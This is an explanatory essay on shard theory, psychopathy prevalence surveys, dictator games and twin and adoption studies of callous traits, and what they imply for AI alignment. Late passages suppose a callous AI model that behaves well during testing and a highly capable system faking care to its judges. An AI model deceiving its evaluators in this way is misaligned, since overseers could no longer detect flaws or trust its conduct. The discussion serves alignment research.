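# Psychopathy, indoctrination and moral variation as evidence on how reliably humans acquire values

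## The claim about human values, and the terms it needs

People come to care about things like honesty, their country or a younger brother only as they grow up, and most adults care at least somewhat about the welfare of others. Psychologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists study how this happens and how it varies. They look at people who show little empathy from childhood on, recruits to cults and violent movements, societies that raise children to different norms, and the few people who give a kidney to a stranger. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue, have recently become interested in the same evidence. Some of them argue that human upbringing shows how a learning system with simple built-in rewards can come to care about others. How much we can learn about machines from the human example depends on how often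 people come to care about others and on how much of that process relies on what they are born with.

### How rewards become values

The argument uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical signal, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that produced a high signal. The rule that generates the signal is the *reward function*. In a person, it consists of innate drives. These are built-in signals, such as pain or the taste of food, that train the brain to repeat or avoid actions. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, says there are dozens of them. *Learned values* are what a person comes to care about through learning. Everyday English uses "what she wants" for both innate drives and learned values,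 which causes much of the confusion in this debate.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, is an account of how innate rewards give rise to learned values. It holds that human values are many separate motivations ("shards") rather than a single overall goal, and that simple innate rewards build them up in a learning brain. Each shard is triggered by particular situations. Turner was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), uses a friend's smile as its example of a rewarding event, but the example works equally well with a younger brother.

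Suppose a three-year-old girl has a new baby brother. Her brain is constantly learning to predict what she will see and hear next, so she soon has a rough model of him, which predicts that he will cry before feeds and stare at faces. One morning she pulls a silly face and he laughs. If she was born with circuitry that responds to smiling faces, his laugh sets off a reward signal, which strengthens whatever she was thinking and doing just beforehand, such as noticing that he was awake and going over to the cot. Researchers call this step credit assignment. After a few hundred repetitions, the sounds that usually precede his laughter become rewarding too, much as a dog comes to like the noise that precedes its treat. By four she goes to him when he cries, and by six she saves him half a biscuit while he is out, even though nobody is there to smile at her for it.

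The girl gets no innate reward when she puts the biscuit aside, and she isn't calculating that she will. Thinking of her brother is now enough to make her more inclined to choose plans that go well for him. She also has a competing motivation, with its own history, to eat the whole biscuit, and the situation determines which one wins. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, Pope described reward as "the chisel that shapes those values". He added that people endorse some of their motivations more firmly than others. Someone might happily take a pill that changed which programming language she was best at, but she would want to go on being a good person. By the same test, the girl at sixteen would presumably refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her brother.

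This story may be incomplete. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared it with psychological and neuroscientific work on learning and found that it matches conditioning well but leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the situations in which people acquired them. A girl whose mother tells her that brothers look after each other might apply the rule at once in places where no smile ever rewarded her. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that a learned desire lasts only while it tracks a persistent pattern in the reward function. When it stops predicting reward, the brain unlearns it. If he is right, the girl's concern survives her brother's worst years only because something innate keeps rewarding it, and he has proposed specific social drives to fill that role.

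### The argument from the human case

Turner and Pope drew out the implications for AI in another 2022 essay, *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*. They start from the premise that the human brain is a learning system. *Shard Theory: An Overview* roughly divides the brain into the subcortex, deep inside, which contains the hardwired reinforcement circuitry, and the neocortex, the folded outer layer, which holds much of what the person has learned. On AXRP, Pope allowed for exceptions to learning, such as the circuits that keep the heart beating, the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, and infants' tendency to look at faces. He doubted that genes directly specify behaviour much more complicated than that.

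They also argue that the innate rewards are fairly crude. Genes can build a detector for sugar on the tongue but can hardly build one for the thought "my brother is unhappy", because a child acquires the concept of her brother after birth and it won't form at a predictable place in her brain. Engineers have a similar problem locating a given concept inside a trained artificial network, and Pope treats this as evidence of how hard it would be for a genome to wire values in directly.

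Yet people often end up caring about others, including those who are out of sight and can never repay them. So some mechanism leads from crude rewards to real concern, and researchers can study it because there are billions of people to observe. Nobody knows of another general intelligence that has developed values humans could live with. Turner and Pope therefore think human development is a better starting point than an idealized design with no working example.

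It is still unclear how crude the innate part is, and in the interview Pope himself described an experiment that suggests it may be less crude than he claims. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, which the rats hated, and they learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experience of it had been bad. Pope's explanation, which follows Byrnes, is that part of the rat's brain learns over a lifetime to predict the taste of salt. This links innate circuitry to whatever the rat knows about where salt is, so when the body runs short, the circuitry can make the place attractive even if the rat has never been rewarded there. If such an arrangement evolved for salt, one may also have evolved for kin or companions, and "simple rewards" would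 then understate what the girl in the example started with.

The evidence needed also depends on the conclusion. One person who sincerely cares about strangers is enough to show that a mechanism exists, and no number of callous people could refute it. Pope needs a stronger conclusion, because he thinks the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, by the process that forms them in humans. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces every feature the camera can record. A painter copying by hand reproduces those features less accurately, but may also reproduce some that nobody thought to specify, such as the brushwork or the smell of the paint. He argues that human values have many such unspecified features. But anyone who plans to rerun the process has to ask how often it succeeds, and people who are callous, indoctrinated or merely different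 are all evidence about that.

Pope thinks the process is robust. He pointed out that blind people hold much the same moral values as sighted people, even though they learn from very different sensory data and evolution can hardly have prepared the brain for blindness. He concluded that morality may be "weirdly easy to learn". The observation is fair, though he offered no study to support it. Blindness removes one channel of information but leaves pain, touch, voices, parental affection and, as far as anyone knows, the innate rewards in place. So the example suggests that moral learning still works when the sensory data change, but it doesn't show what happens when the rewards differ or when the people raising a child have other aims.

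The step from brains to machines needs separate support, which Pope finds in similarities between the two. For example, a linear mapping from a trained language model's internal activity predicts brain activity recorded in people processing the same text much better than a mapping from an untrained model does. This is evidence that the model and the brain represent language similarly, but it doesn't show that they would have similar motives. Turner does not want to extrapolate from humans to AI without understanding the mechanism, and he grants that a process like human upbringing could work in people and fail in machines, for instance because the two kinds of network tend to generalize differently. But he asks critics for an explanation of failure in machines that doesn't also predict failure in humans.

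### What "reliable" could mean

In 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose returned to the subject in an essay, *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes quotes the passage in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They wrote that most people take on the values of their culture pretty well and are reasonably pro-social. But they called human alignment "highly imperfect" because many people are selfish when they can get away with it, norms drift over time, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents say to rebel. These claims are all plausible, and they involve at least four different meanings of "reliable".

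One measure of how reliably humans acquire values is how many people end up caring about others. To count them, a researcher has to decide how much concern is enough, and changing that threshold can change the count a great deal.

Another is how widely people differ. Imagine two schools that score the same on average for kindness. In one, nearly every pupil is moderately kind; in the other most are very kind and a handful are cruel. Anyone choosing a single pupil to trust with something dangerous would care about the difference, and the average conceals it. (Pope regards human variation as good news for alignment, on grounds that have most to do with unusually altruistic people.)

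Learned values also differ in their stability under pressure. The girl with the biscuit may be kind at home but join in when her friends torment a smaller child. Temptation, fear, orders from above and long isolation test values in ways that an ordinary week does not. Power tests them too, and "selfish when they can get away with it" describes people whose good conduct depended partly on someone watching.

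Finally, reliability can mean that people acquire the values their upbringing aimed at. This meaning differs sharply from the others. A warrior society that wants its sons to despise outsiders, and raises such sons generation after generation, has an extremely dependable method. A daughter who rejects her parents' creed and becomes a devoted nurse is a failure by their standard, though a success by most others. For AI alignment, this meaning matters most to developers who have particular values in mind. How often concern for others forms at all matters more to someone who mainly fears a machine indifferent to human welfare.

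### Three ways the outcome can differ

The evidence on human outcomes concerns three kinds of departure, which call for different explanations. In the first, concern for others never properly forms. The most common clinical term here is *psychopathy*, a cluster of adult traits that includes lack of empathy and remorse, manipulativeness, and impulsive antisocial conduct. The traits come in degrees, so of two people with similar scores, one can be mainly cold and the other mainly reckless. In children and adolescents, researchers study *callous-unemotional traits*, meaning low empathy, low guilt and shallow emotion, as a possible precursor. A child with these traits is at higher risk of becoming a psychopathic adult but is far from certain to become one.

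Members of cults and armed movements have often grown up with ordinary concern for others, and many keep it. A recruit may share his food with his comrades and risk his life for them while treating everyone outside the group as vermin. The change is in his *moral circle*, the set of beings whose welfare he cares about, or in his beliefs about who threatens whom. Even if his victims can't tell him from a psychopath, calling him one would misidentify the mechanism behind his behavior.

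Lastly, societies teach different values, and their children mostly learn them. Communities disagree about what people owe to strangers or cousins, and about when revenge is a duty. Despite these differences, the learning may have worked in every child. This variation suggests both that people acquire values reliably and that the values they acquire depend heavily on who teaches them.

These can overlap in one person. An armed group may attract people who were already callous, and a society that honours cruelty may reward them. A high rate of callousness among a movement's members therefore doesn't show by itself whether the movement made them callous or recruited people who already were.

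### Behaviour, self-report and values

Researchers can't observe values directly, so they infer them from what people do or from how people, their parents or their teachers describe them. The word *prosociality* obscures the difference between behavior and values, because writers use it both for acting to benefit others and for being motivated to do so. A boy who gives his sister half a biscuit has acted prosocially, but he may have done it because he cares about her or because his mother was watching.

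The gap is widest in the cases that matter most here. A January 2026 article on AI from USC Dornsife, the University of Southern California's college of arts and sciences, described sociopaths (a popular word for much the same people as psychopaths) as feeling no empathy and learning to react to other people's emotions in a purely cerebral way. This is blunter than the clinical definition, but it shows how someone can learn the right responses without the concern that normally produces them. Questionnaires help only partly, since a manipulative person has reasons to answer them falsely. Honest self-reports are also imperfect evidence. Pope argues that a person can introspect on what her learning has produced at one moment but not on the process that produced it, so her account of why she cares is evidence that needs interpretation.

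If shard theory is right, people's values depend on context and show up in some settings but not others. A laboratory game with anonymous strangers would then measure only the motivations that the game triggers, and kindness in the game might not predict kindness in a famine or a barracks.

### Two questions for the evidence

*Shard Theory: An Overview* treats a developing human as having two settings, experience from the world and reinforcement from innate circuitry, and asks what values result when each changes. Answering this requires evidence about the effect of each setting.

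How reliably do people acquire values across the range of upbringings they actually receive? And how much of their success depends on innate machinery that is specifically social, rather than on general learning plus a few crude rewards?

Byrnes thinks the passage from Pope and Belrose conflates two explanations of why people are kind. One is that humans have evolved drives that make them want, to some extent, to be kind, to fit in and to imitate people they admire. The other is that parents and society use rewards and punishments to shape children into kind adults. He leans strongly toward the evolved drives. He grants that parents can certainly ruin a child through starvation, isolation or lead poisoning, but crediting them with making children kind sounds to him almost as absurd as crediting them with children's four-chambered hearts. Pope's view is closer to this than the heart comparison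 implies. He told AXRP that he is not a blank-slatist and that his starting guess for any behavioural trait is about half genes and half environment. He thinks genes act mainly by setting the reward circuitry, as when a person whose circuitry responds strongly to sugar grows up fond of sweets. He and Byrnes still disagree about how elaborate the social part of that circuitry is and how much it contributes to people's values.

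Heritability is the share of the differences between people in one population that is associated with genetic differences between them. It doesn't measure whether a trait is innate. Nearly everyone has a four-chambered heart, so there is little variation for genes to explain, but the heart's design is clearly innate. A social drive that almost all humans share would be just as hard to detect from heritability. Studying people in whom such a drive is weak or missing may be more informative.

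The claim matters for AI because it bears on what a developer would have to supply. If a few crude rewards and a decent environment are enough, developers could come close to simply copying the human example. Byrnes estimates that the part of the innate drives related to compassion would probably take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (a program sketched in informal notation). That is small beside a modern AI model, but nobody knows what the lines are. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he still lists the code that would lead to good prosocial motivations as an unsolved problem.

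## Surveys of how common callousness is

Researchers have tried harder to measure how common psychopathy is than they have for any other failure of human concern for others. Their estimates for ordinary adults range from zero to about one in five, depending on what they count as psychopathy and whom they ask.

### How the Psychopathy Checklist works

Robert Hare, a psychologist, published the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) in 1991. An assessor interviews the person, reads the case files and scores each of 20 items 0 if it doesn't apply, 1 if it partly applies and 2 if it clearly applies, for a total of up to 40. According to *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), researchers most often classify a person as a psychopath at 30 or above, and some use 25 to mark a high "subclinical" level. A shorter screening version, the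 PCL:SV, has 12 items, a maximum score of 24 and no need for case files. Its usual cut-offs are 18 for psychopathy and 13 for the subclinical level.

These cut-offs are conventions, and changing them changes how many people count as psychopaths. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, a pilot study of 35 men, gives the cut-off as 30 in the United States and 25 in Europe. One of the men reached 30 and four more scored between 25 and 29, so the sample would include one psychopath by the American cut-off and five by the European one. The median score was 17.

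The choice of items also affects the count. Hare built on the work of Hervey Cleckley, who in the 1940s described people without remorse, shame or the ability to love, some of whom never committed a crime. But Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and its items include juvenile delinquency, revocation of parole and criminal versatility. Only eight of the 20 cover manipulativeness and lack of feeling. A cold, scheming office manager who leads an orderly life and has never been in trouble could get full marks on all eight and still total only 16. So checklist surveys probably undercount callous people, because they count only those who also lead disorderly or antisocial lives.

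### Population estimates

In *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population*, Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009) used the screening version with 638 people aged 16 to 74 in households across England, Wales and Scotland. Using the lower of the two cut-offs, 13, they estimated that 0.6% of the population were psychopaths (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 1.6%). That is equivalent to about four people in the sample, so two more or two fewer would have changed the estimate a lot.

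A household survey leaves out prisoners, but including them wouldn't change the national figure much. In the North American samples in the checklist's manual, 15.7% of male prisoners reached the cut-off score of 30. Even if a country jailed one adult in a hundred and the same share of them reached the cut-off, they would add about 0.16 of a percentage point.

Sanz-García and colleagues combined 15 studies from seven countries, with 16 samples and 11,497 people. They estimated the overall prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5%, but the rate varied widely with the instrument, the type of participant and sex.

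| Samples | Estimated prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or PCL:SV | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Employees of organizations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

The estimates differ partly because the studies use different definitions. Two of the student studies counted anyone who scored 3 or more on at least half of 16 questionnaire items. Several others used T-scores, which set the average of a reference group at 50 and its standard deviation at 10, and counted people above 70. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the reference group will score above 70, however callous the group is overall, and nearly 7% will score above 65, the cut-off used in one Australian study. Prevalence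 figures of this kind therefore mostly reflect the threshold. Short questionnaires can produce even higher figures. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes a survey of 723 community adults in which 12% passed the screening cut-off for psychopathic traits on a brief self-report scale.

The type of sample seems to matter at least as much as the instrument. When Sanz-García and colleagues included both in one statistical model, the type of sample still clearly predicted the rate, while the instrument narrowly missed significance. With only 16 samples, they couldn't properly separate the two effects. The high figure for organizations rests on only three studies and 668 people, including managers, purchasing professionals and the staff of an advertising agency.

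The 1.2% figure from the checklist also comes partly from unusual samples. One consists of 203 American managers and executives, who may score higher than average. Another consists of 224 Canadian men and excludes anyone with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that many high scorers would qualify for.

Newer surveys haven't settled how common psychopathy is. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) gave 682 people a standard personality inventory, applied six definitions of psychopathy from competing theories, and found low rates under all of them. *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population* (Berluti, Ploe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 289 adults, recruited to match the American population, using the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure, a questionnaire that scores boldness, disinhibition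 and meanness separately. People with high scores for boldness or disinhibition reported more criminal behaviour, but those with high scores for meanness did not. Meanness is the scale closest to callousness, so criminal records may be a poor way to find callous people.

A reasonable estimate is that about one adult in a hundred is a psychopath by the checklist's definition, though the true rate could be about three times higher or lower. The 4.5% figure draws too heavily on questionnaires filled in by students and office workers. The number of people who are callous but law-abiding is much less certain.

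### A category or the end of a continuum

If psychopaths were a distinct kind of person, there would be one correct cut-off score for researchers to find. Statisticians can look for such a boundary using taxometric analysis. If there are two kinds of people, and psychopaths both lie more and feel less remorse, then lying and remorselessness will be only weakly correlated among people with very low or very high scores, because nearly everyone in each of those groups is the same kind of person. The correlation will peak among people with middling scores, where the two kinds mix. If there is only a continuum, no such peak will appear.

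In 2007, Jean-Pierre Guay and colleagues ran analyses of this type on the checklist scores of several thousand male prisoners, and in 2018 they did the same with women's scores. Sanz-García and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that psychopathy is a continuum, along with studies that link it to ordinary personality traits. The scores that Berluti and colleagues collected also followed a bell curve, with no separate cluster at the top.

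Taxometric results favour a continuum of psychopathic traits over a distinct psychopathic group, though some other evidence seems to point the other way. *Psychopathic personality in the general population* (2017) used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores, on 2,500 adults. It found five groups among men and five among women, each including a psychopathic group with more aggression and offending than the rest. The taxometric results bear more directly on whether such a group is distinct, because a method that looks for groups will usually return some. Latent profile analysis could easily produce a "large" group from a smooth range of heights and weights.

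A continuum can still have a dangerous end. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (2026) cites a British finding that people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of the population but accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years, 25 times their share. (Some of this is circular, because the checklist gives points for antisocial conduct.)

This means there is no natural failure rate for the argument from human upbringing to use. The 1.2% is the share of people who score beyond a conventional cutoff, and others just below it are nearly as callous. But a smooth spread of scores doesn't prove that the same causes produced all of them. Height also varies smoothly, even though a single mutation makes a few people very short.

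### The middle of the distribution

Surveys of psychopathy provide little evidence about how much the other 98 or 99% of people care about others. Economists have studied this with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player some money, such as $10, and lets her give any part of it to a stranger, who has no say in the split. The players usually don't know each other's identity and won't meet again, so she has little to gain by being generous.

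Christoph Engel combined more than a hundred of these experiments in 2011 and found that players gave away about 28% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing, one in six split the money equally and about one in twenty gave all of it. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed his results with one important exception. Engel had found no significant effect of letting players also take money from the stranger, but Zhang and Ortmann found that this option substantially reduces giving. Some people who give when they can't take evidently don't care much about the stranger's welfare.

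The share of people who lack concern for others is about 1% or more than a third, depending on the threshold. The second figure would be a poor measure of callousness, because a man who keeps his $10 may spend every weekend looking after his mother, and he has broken no rule by keeping money that the experimenter gave him. The game does fit Pope and Belrose's mixed picture of human kindness, since most players give something to a stranger who can't reward them, and most keep the larger part.

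The game and the questionnaires seem to measure related things at the extreme. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* compared people in the top 5% of scores on the Triarchic measure with demographically similar controls. Social discounting is how quickly someone's willingness to give up money for another person falls as that person becomes more distant, from a sister to a neighbour to a stranger. This willingness fell faster in the high scorers than in the controls.

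### People who might pass as caring

All these figures would be too low if some callous people hide their callousness well. With the full checklist, unlike a questionnaire, the assessor can compare what a person says with the files. The screening version doesn't require this, and a charming liar with no record might well score low on it.

One commentator on shard theory argues that there may be no "perfect psychopaths", people who act like a caring person almost all the time and deceive others only when the stakes are highest. In the commentator's view, this act is too hard to keep up. Honest people volunteer information about themselves, including their faults, and a liar who imitates the habit has more and more stories to keep consistent. Feelings like guilt are hard to fake for someone who has never had them, much as a person without a sense of smell would eventually slip up in a conversation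 about perfume. People also can't change their temperament at will, and they live among others of similar intelligence whose ancestors had strong reasons to get good at judging character.

The commentator calls this armchair psychology, and the main example is an investor's praise for his wife's ability to see through fakers. There is also a selection problem, because we only know about the psychopaths somebody noticed, and their failure to blend in is not evidence about anyone who succeeded. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* observes that some people with psychopathic features operate within conventional society for years but harm the people around them. They have escaped the police, but that does not mean they have fooled their families.

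Better evidence would need a measure of callousness that doesn't depend on reputation or self-description. *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses to images* explores one candidate, the brief change in heart rate when a threatening or distressing picture catches someone's attention. If such a measure proved accurate, researchers could use it on a large ordinary sample, then ask spouses and old colleagues who hadn't seen the results how caring each person was. Perfect psychopaths would show a callous pattern of responses but be described as very caring. If almost everyone with that pattern had also left several people feeling used, the commentator would have a strong case. Researchers could also follow children whom teachers rated as callous before they had much practice at hiding it, and see how many become adults about whom nobody complains. But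 some of those adults would really have changed, so this study would need the independent measure too.

The commentator concedes that the argument weakens as capabilities rise. A system much more capable than its judges might be able to fake everything.

### From a rate among people to a trained model

Suppose, for illustration, that any newly formed mind has a 1.2% chance of turning out callous. Among a million people who grow up separately, about 12,000 will be callous, and the number will almost always be between 11,600 and 12,400. Now suppose a developer trains a single model, with the same 1.2% chance, and runs a million copies of it. Either none of the copies will be callous (a 98.8% chance) or all of them will be (a 1.2% chance). The expected number is 12,000 in both cases, but the standard deviation is about 109 for the people and about 109,000 for the copies.

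A society can cope with 12,000 callous people in a million because the other 988,000 can warn each other, refuse to deal with them and imprison the violent ones. If every copy of an AI model is callous, no sound copies remain to do this. Copying does make inspection easier, since a developer who thoroughly examines one copy learns about all of them and can withdraw them together if something is wrong. But that only helps if the examination can detect callousness in a model that behaves well during testing.

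Real systems would fall between the two extremes. Copies of a model get different instructions and face different situations, so a defect might show up in only some of them if motivations depend on context, as proponents of shard theory claim. Companies train their own models but use similar methods and data, so the models' failures may coincide more often than those of unrelated people.

The 1.2% figure describes variation among people who share almost all their genes and were nearly all brought up by somebody, so it doesn't carry over to machines. Developers need to know how often a training run goes wrong, and human surveys are evidence about that only to the extent that a training run resembles a human birth and childhood. If people's concern for others depends on innate circuitry that AI systems lack and training doesn't replace, the failure rate for machines could be close to 100% even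 if all these surveys are correct.

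## Twin and adoption studies of callousness

A callous father may pass on genes that make his son more likely to be callous, and he may also hit him. If the son grows up callous, family history alone can't show which of these mattered. In a sample of 550 adolescent twins, *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* (Dotterer, Burt and colleagues, 2021) found that parents with more of the cold, manipulative traits of psychopathy had more callous children and treated them more harshly and with less warmth. Researchers use twins and adopted children to separate the genetic influence from that of parenting.

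### How the twin method works

Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in callousness than fraternal twins, genes are the likely reason.

The usual model divides the differences between children into three parts that add up to 1. A is the part that goes with genes, and it is the heritability. C, the shared environment, covers anything outside the genes that makes twins alike, such as a father who loses his temper with both of them. E, the nonshared environment, covers whatever makes them differ, such as a friend whom only one of them has, and it also absorbs errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have all of C but only half of A:

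- identical-twin correlation = A + C
- fraternal-twin correlation = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½A, which leads to the formulas of the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

- A = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)
- C = 2 × fraternal-twin correlation − identical-twin correlation
- E = 1 − identical-twin correlation

If the scores of identical twins correlate at 0.7 and those of fraternal twins at 0.4, the heritability is twice the difference, or 0.6. The shared environment contributes twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one, or 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The remaining 0.3 is nonshared environment and error, the only things in the model that can make identical twins differ.

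The calculation depends on several assumptions. The most disputed is that the environmental influences on the trait are no more alike for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If identical twins share more of their friends, and friends influence callousness, the formulas count that influence as genetic. The formulas also assume that the effects of genes add up, that twins develop much like other children, and that parents don't choose partners who resemble them in the trait. If callous people tend to marry each other, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas will understate heritability.

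Even if all of this holds, A includes effects that pass through other people. A baby born with a ready smile gets more smiles back. If those smiles make her kinder, the twin method counts the effect as genetic, although she learned to be kind from how people treated her.

### How heritable callousness is

In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues published an early estimate of heritability based on seven-year-olds in the Twins Early Development Study (TEDS), which recruited twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. They took the children teachers rated as very callous and looked at how callous their co-twins were. Suppose the callous children score 2 points above the average, their identical co-twins 1.4 points and their fraternal co-twins 0.8. The co-twins then show 70% and 40% of the gap, and doubling the difference between those percentages gives a heritability of 60% for the gap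 between callous children and everyone else. The real scores gave 67%, according to *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, a later study that found a role for the shared environment as well.

*Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) analysed 8,958 twin pairs from TEDS between ages 7 and 16. Mothers answered seven questions, such as whether the child was considerate of other people's feelings.

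| Age | Identical-twin correlation | Fraternal-twin correlation | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The last three columns come from a fitted statistical model, but Falconer's formulas give nearly the same results. At age 9, for example, they give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. Other studies of children and young people have estimated heritability at between 36% and 78%.

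The estimated contribution of the shared environment after age 7 may be partly due to mothers rating both of their twins. A mother who views her children too favorably will make them look more alike than they are. Takahashi and colleagues cite a study by Henry and colleagues that used teachers' ratings of 622 pairs between ages 7 and 12 and detected no influence of the shared environment.

Callousness is heritable, but it can change as children grow up. The correlation between children's scores at 7 and at 16 was only 0.31, so many of the most callous seven-year-olds were no longer near the top nine years later. Takahashi and colleagues estimated that genetic differences explained 76.5% of the variation in children's underlying starting level and 43.6% of the variation in how steeply their scores then rose or fell. The two sets of genetic influences barely overlapped.

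In younger children, experience seems to matter more for change. Hung, Ganiban and Saudino (2025), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Development of Callous-Unemotional Behaviors*, followed 310 twin pairs from age 3 to 5. Callous behaviour declined overall, and genes explained most of the stability in children's rank. But how much each child changed depended mainly on the nonshared environment.

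### What parents contribute

If genes explain so much, harsh parenting may matter less than it seems to. Pezzoli and colleagues (2024), in *Reciprocal Effects Between Negative Parenting and Children’s Callous-Unemotional Traits*, tested this with 9,260 TEDS pairs between ages 7 and 12. They looked at whether negative discipline and negative feelings towards a child predicted later callousness once they had accounted for how callous the child already was. They also tested the reverse, whether a callous child made parents harsher. Both effects were small, and what effect parenting had came mostly from genetic and shared environmental factors. (A parent's behaviour can have a genetic component in a twin study because children's genes affect how their parents treat them.)

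Comparing identical twins with each other removes genetic differences. In 2018, Waller and colleagues compared pairs whose parents treated the two children differently. According to *Annual Research Review*, a 2025 review of early conduct problems, the twin who received harsher parenting tended to be more callous and more aggressive, while the twin who received less warmth tended to be more callous but not more aggressive. These differences may reflect an effect of parenting, but Waller and colleagues measured parenting and callousness at the same time, so the parents may instead have been reacting to a child who was already colder. Takahashi and colleagues make this point and cite an earlier study that followed identical twins over time and found no such effect of harsh parenting after accounting for the twins' initial differences.

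Adoption studies help separate the effects of genes and upbringing because adopted children are raised by people other than their genetic parents. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents*, a review, describes two studies of 561 adopted children, their birth mothers and their adoptive families. In one, children of fearless birth mothers tended to be fearless at 18 months and callous at 27 months. Having a very positive adoptive mother weakened this path from fearlessness to callousness. Children also tended to be more callous if their birth mothers were low in affiliation, meaning interest in being close to other people. Hyde and colleagues (2016) found that good adoptive parenting protects children at genetic risk, and Takahashi and colleagues list warmth and consistent reinforcement among its helpful features.

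Adoption studies also have weaknesses. A birth mother provides the prenatal environment as well as half the child's genes, and her stress during pregnancy may affect the child, as *Examination of promotive and protective effects on early adolescent prosocial behavior* points out. Agencies also screen adoptive parents, so these samples probably contain few violent or neglectful homes.

*Association between childhood maltreatment and callous-unemotional traits in youth* (Todorov, Devine and De Brito, 2023) combined 29 studies of 9,894 children and adolescents and found a correlation of 0.19 between maltreatment and callousness (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.24). If both followed a bell curve, about 56% of the more maltreated half would be in the more callous half, compared with 44% of the less maltreated half. Physical abuse, emotional abuse, physical neglect and emotional neglect were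 each linked to callousness, but sexual abuse showed no clear link.

The correlation may overstate or understate the harm that maltreatment does. Most of the participants were in custody or treatment, and in 25 of the 29 studies they reported their own maltreatment from memory. Only one study followed people over time. The correlation may also reflect inherited callousness, since parents who maltreat their children are usually genetically related to them.

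Ordinary differences in parenting probably have a small effect on callousness on average. The effect may be larger for children at genetic risk, because the adoption studies found that good parenting weakened the link between a birth mother's traits and her child's callousness. But those studies looked at very young children, and nobody knows how many of the children who benefited will still be less callous as adults.

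### Callous children who are anxious

Researchers call callousness in children *primary* when it comes with little anxiety and *secondary* when it comes with a lot, a distinction that goes back to Karpman's 1941 work on psychopathy. They suspect that primary callousness is mainly inherited and that secondary callousness is an adaptation to adversity, as when a child of violent parents learns to shut down feelings that are too painful.

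The cause of callousness matters for the argument from human upbringing. A boy who is callous because he inherited unusual drives began learning with different drives from most children. But if he was born with ordinary drives and maltreatment made him callous, the same learning process that usually produces concern for others produced callousness instead.

Todorov and colleagues found that maltreatment and callousness were more strongly linked in samples with more anxiety, as the theory predicts. But they couldn't compare primary and secondary callousness directly. Many studies define the secondary type partly by whether the child was maltreated, which makes any link with maltreatment circular.

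*Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds*, the first twin test, used Viding's sample and estimated the heritability of callousness at 75% among 627 callous children with low anxiety and 66% among 119 with high anxiety. The difference was in the predicted direction but wasn't statistically significant, and the high-anxiety group was small.

Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, used the whole range of scores instead of two groups. They studied 1,196 twins from poorer neighbourhoods in Michigan and 13,486 seven-year-olds from TEDS, and let the sizes of A and E vary with a child's anxiety. In both samples, E was larger in more anxious children, meaning that their callousness depended more on things the other twin didn't share.

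In the TEDS sample, A also shrank as anxiety increased. Squaring the coefficients of the model without a shared environment gives a heritability of about 87% at the lowest level of anxiety and 22% at the highest. However, A grew with anxiety when Tomlinson and colleagues included the shared environment and let it vary with anxiety too. They attribute the reversal to unstable estimates and describe the fuller model's fit as only slightly better. But its AIC, a standard index of fit, was better by about 131 points, and statisticians usually treat a difference of 10 as large.

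The evidence that genes matter less for anxious callous children is weak, but there is better evidence that individual experience matters more. Perlstein, Hawes and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic versus environmental influences on callous–unemotional traits in preadolescence*, similarly found in 772 American pairs that the nonshared environment had more influence on children who felt less accepted by their parents.

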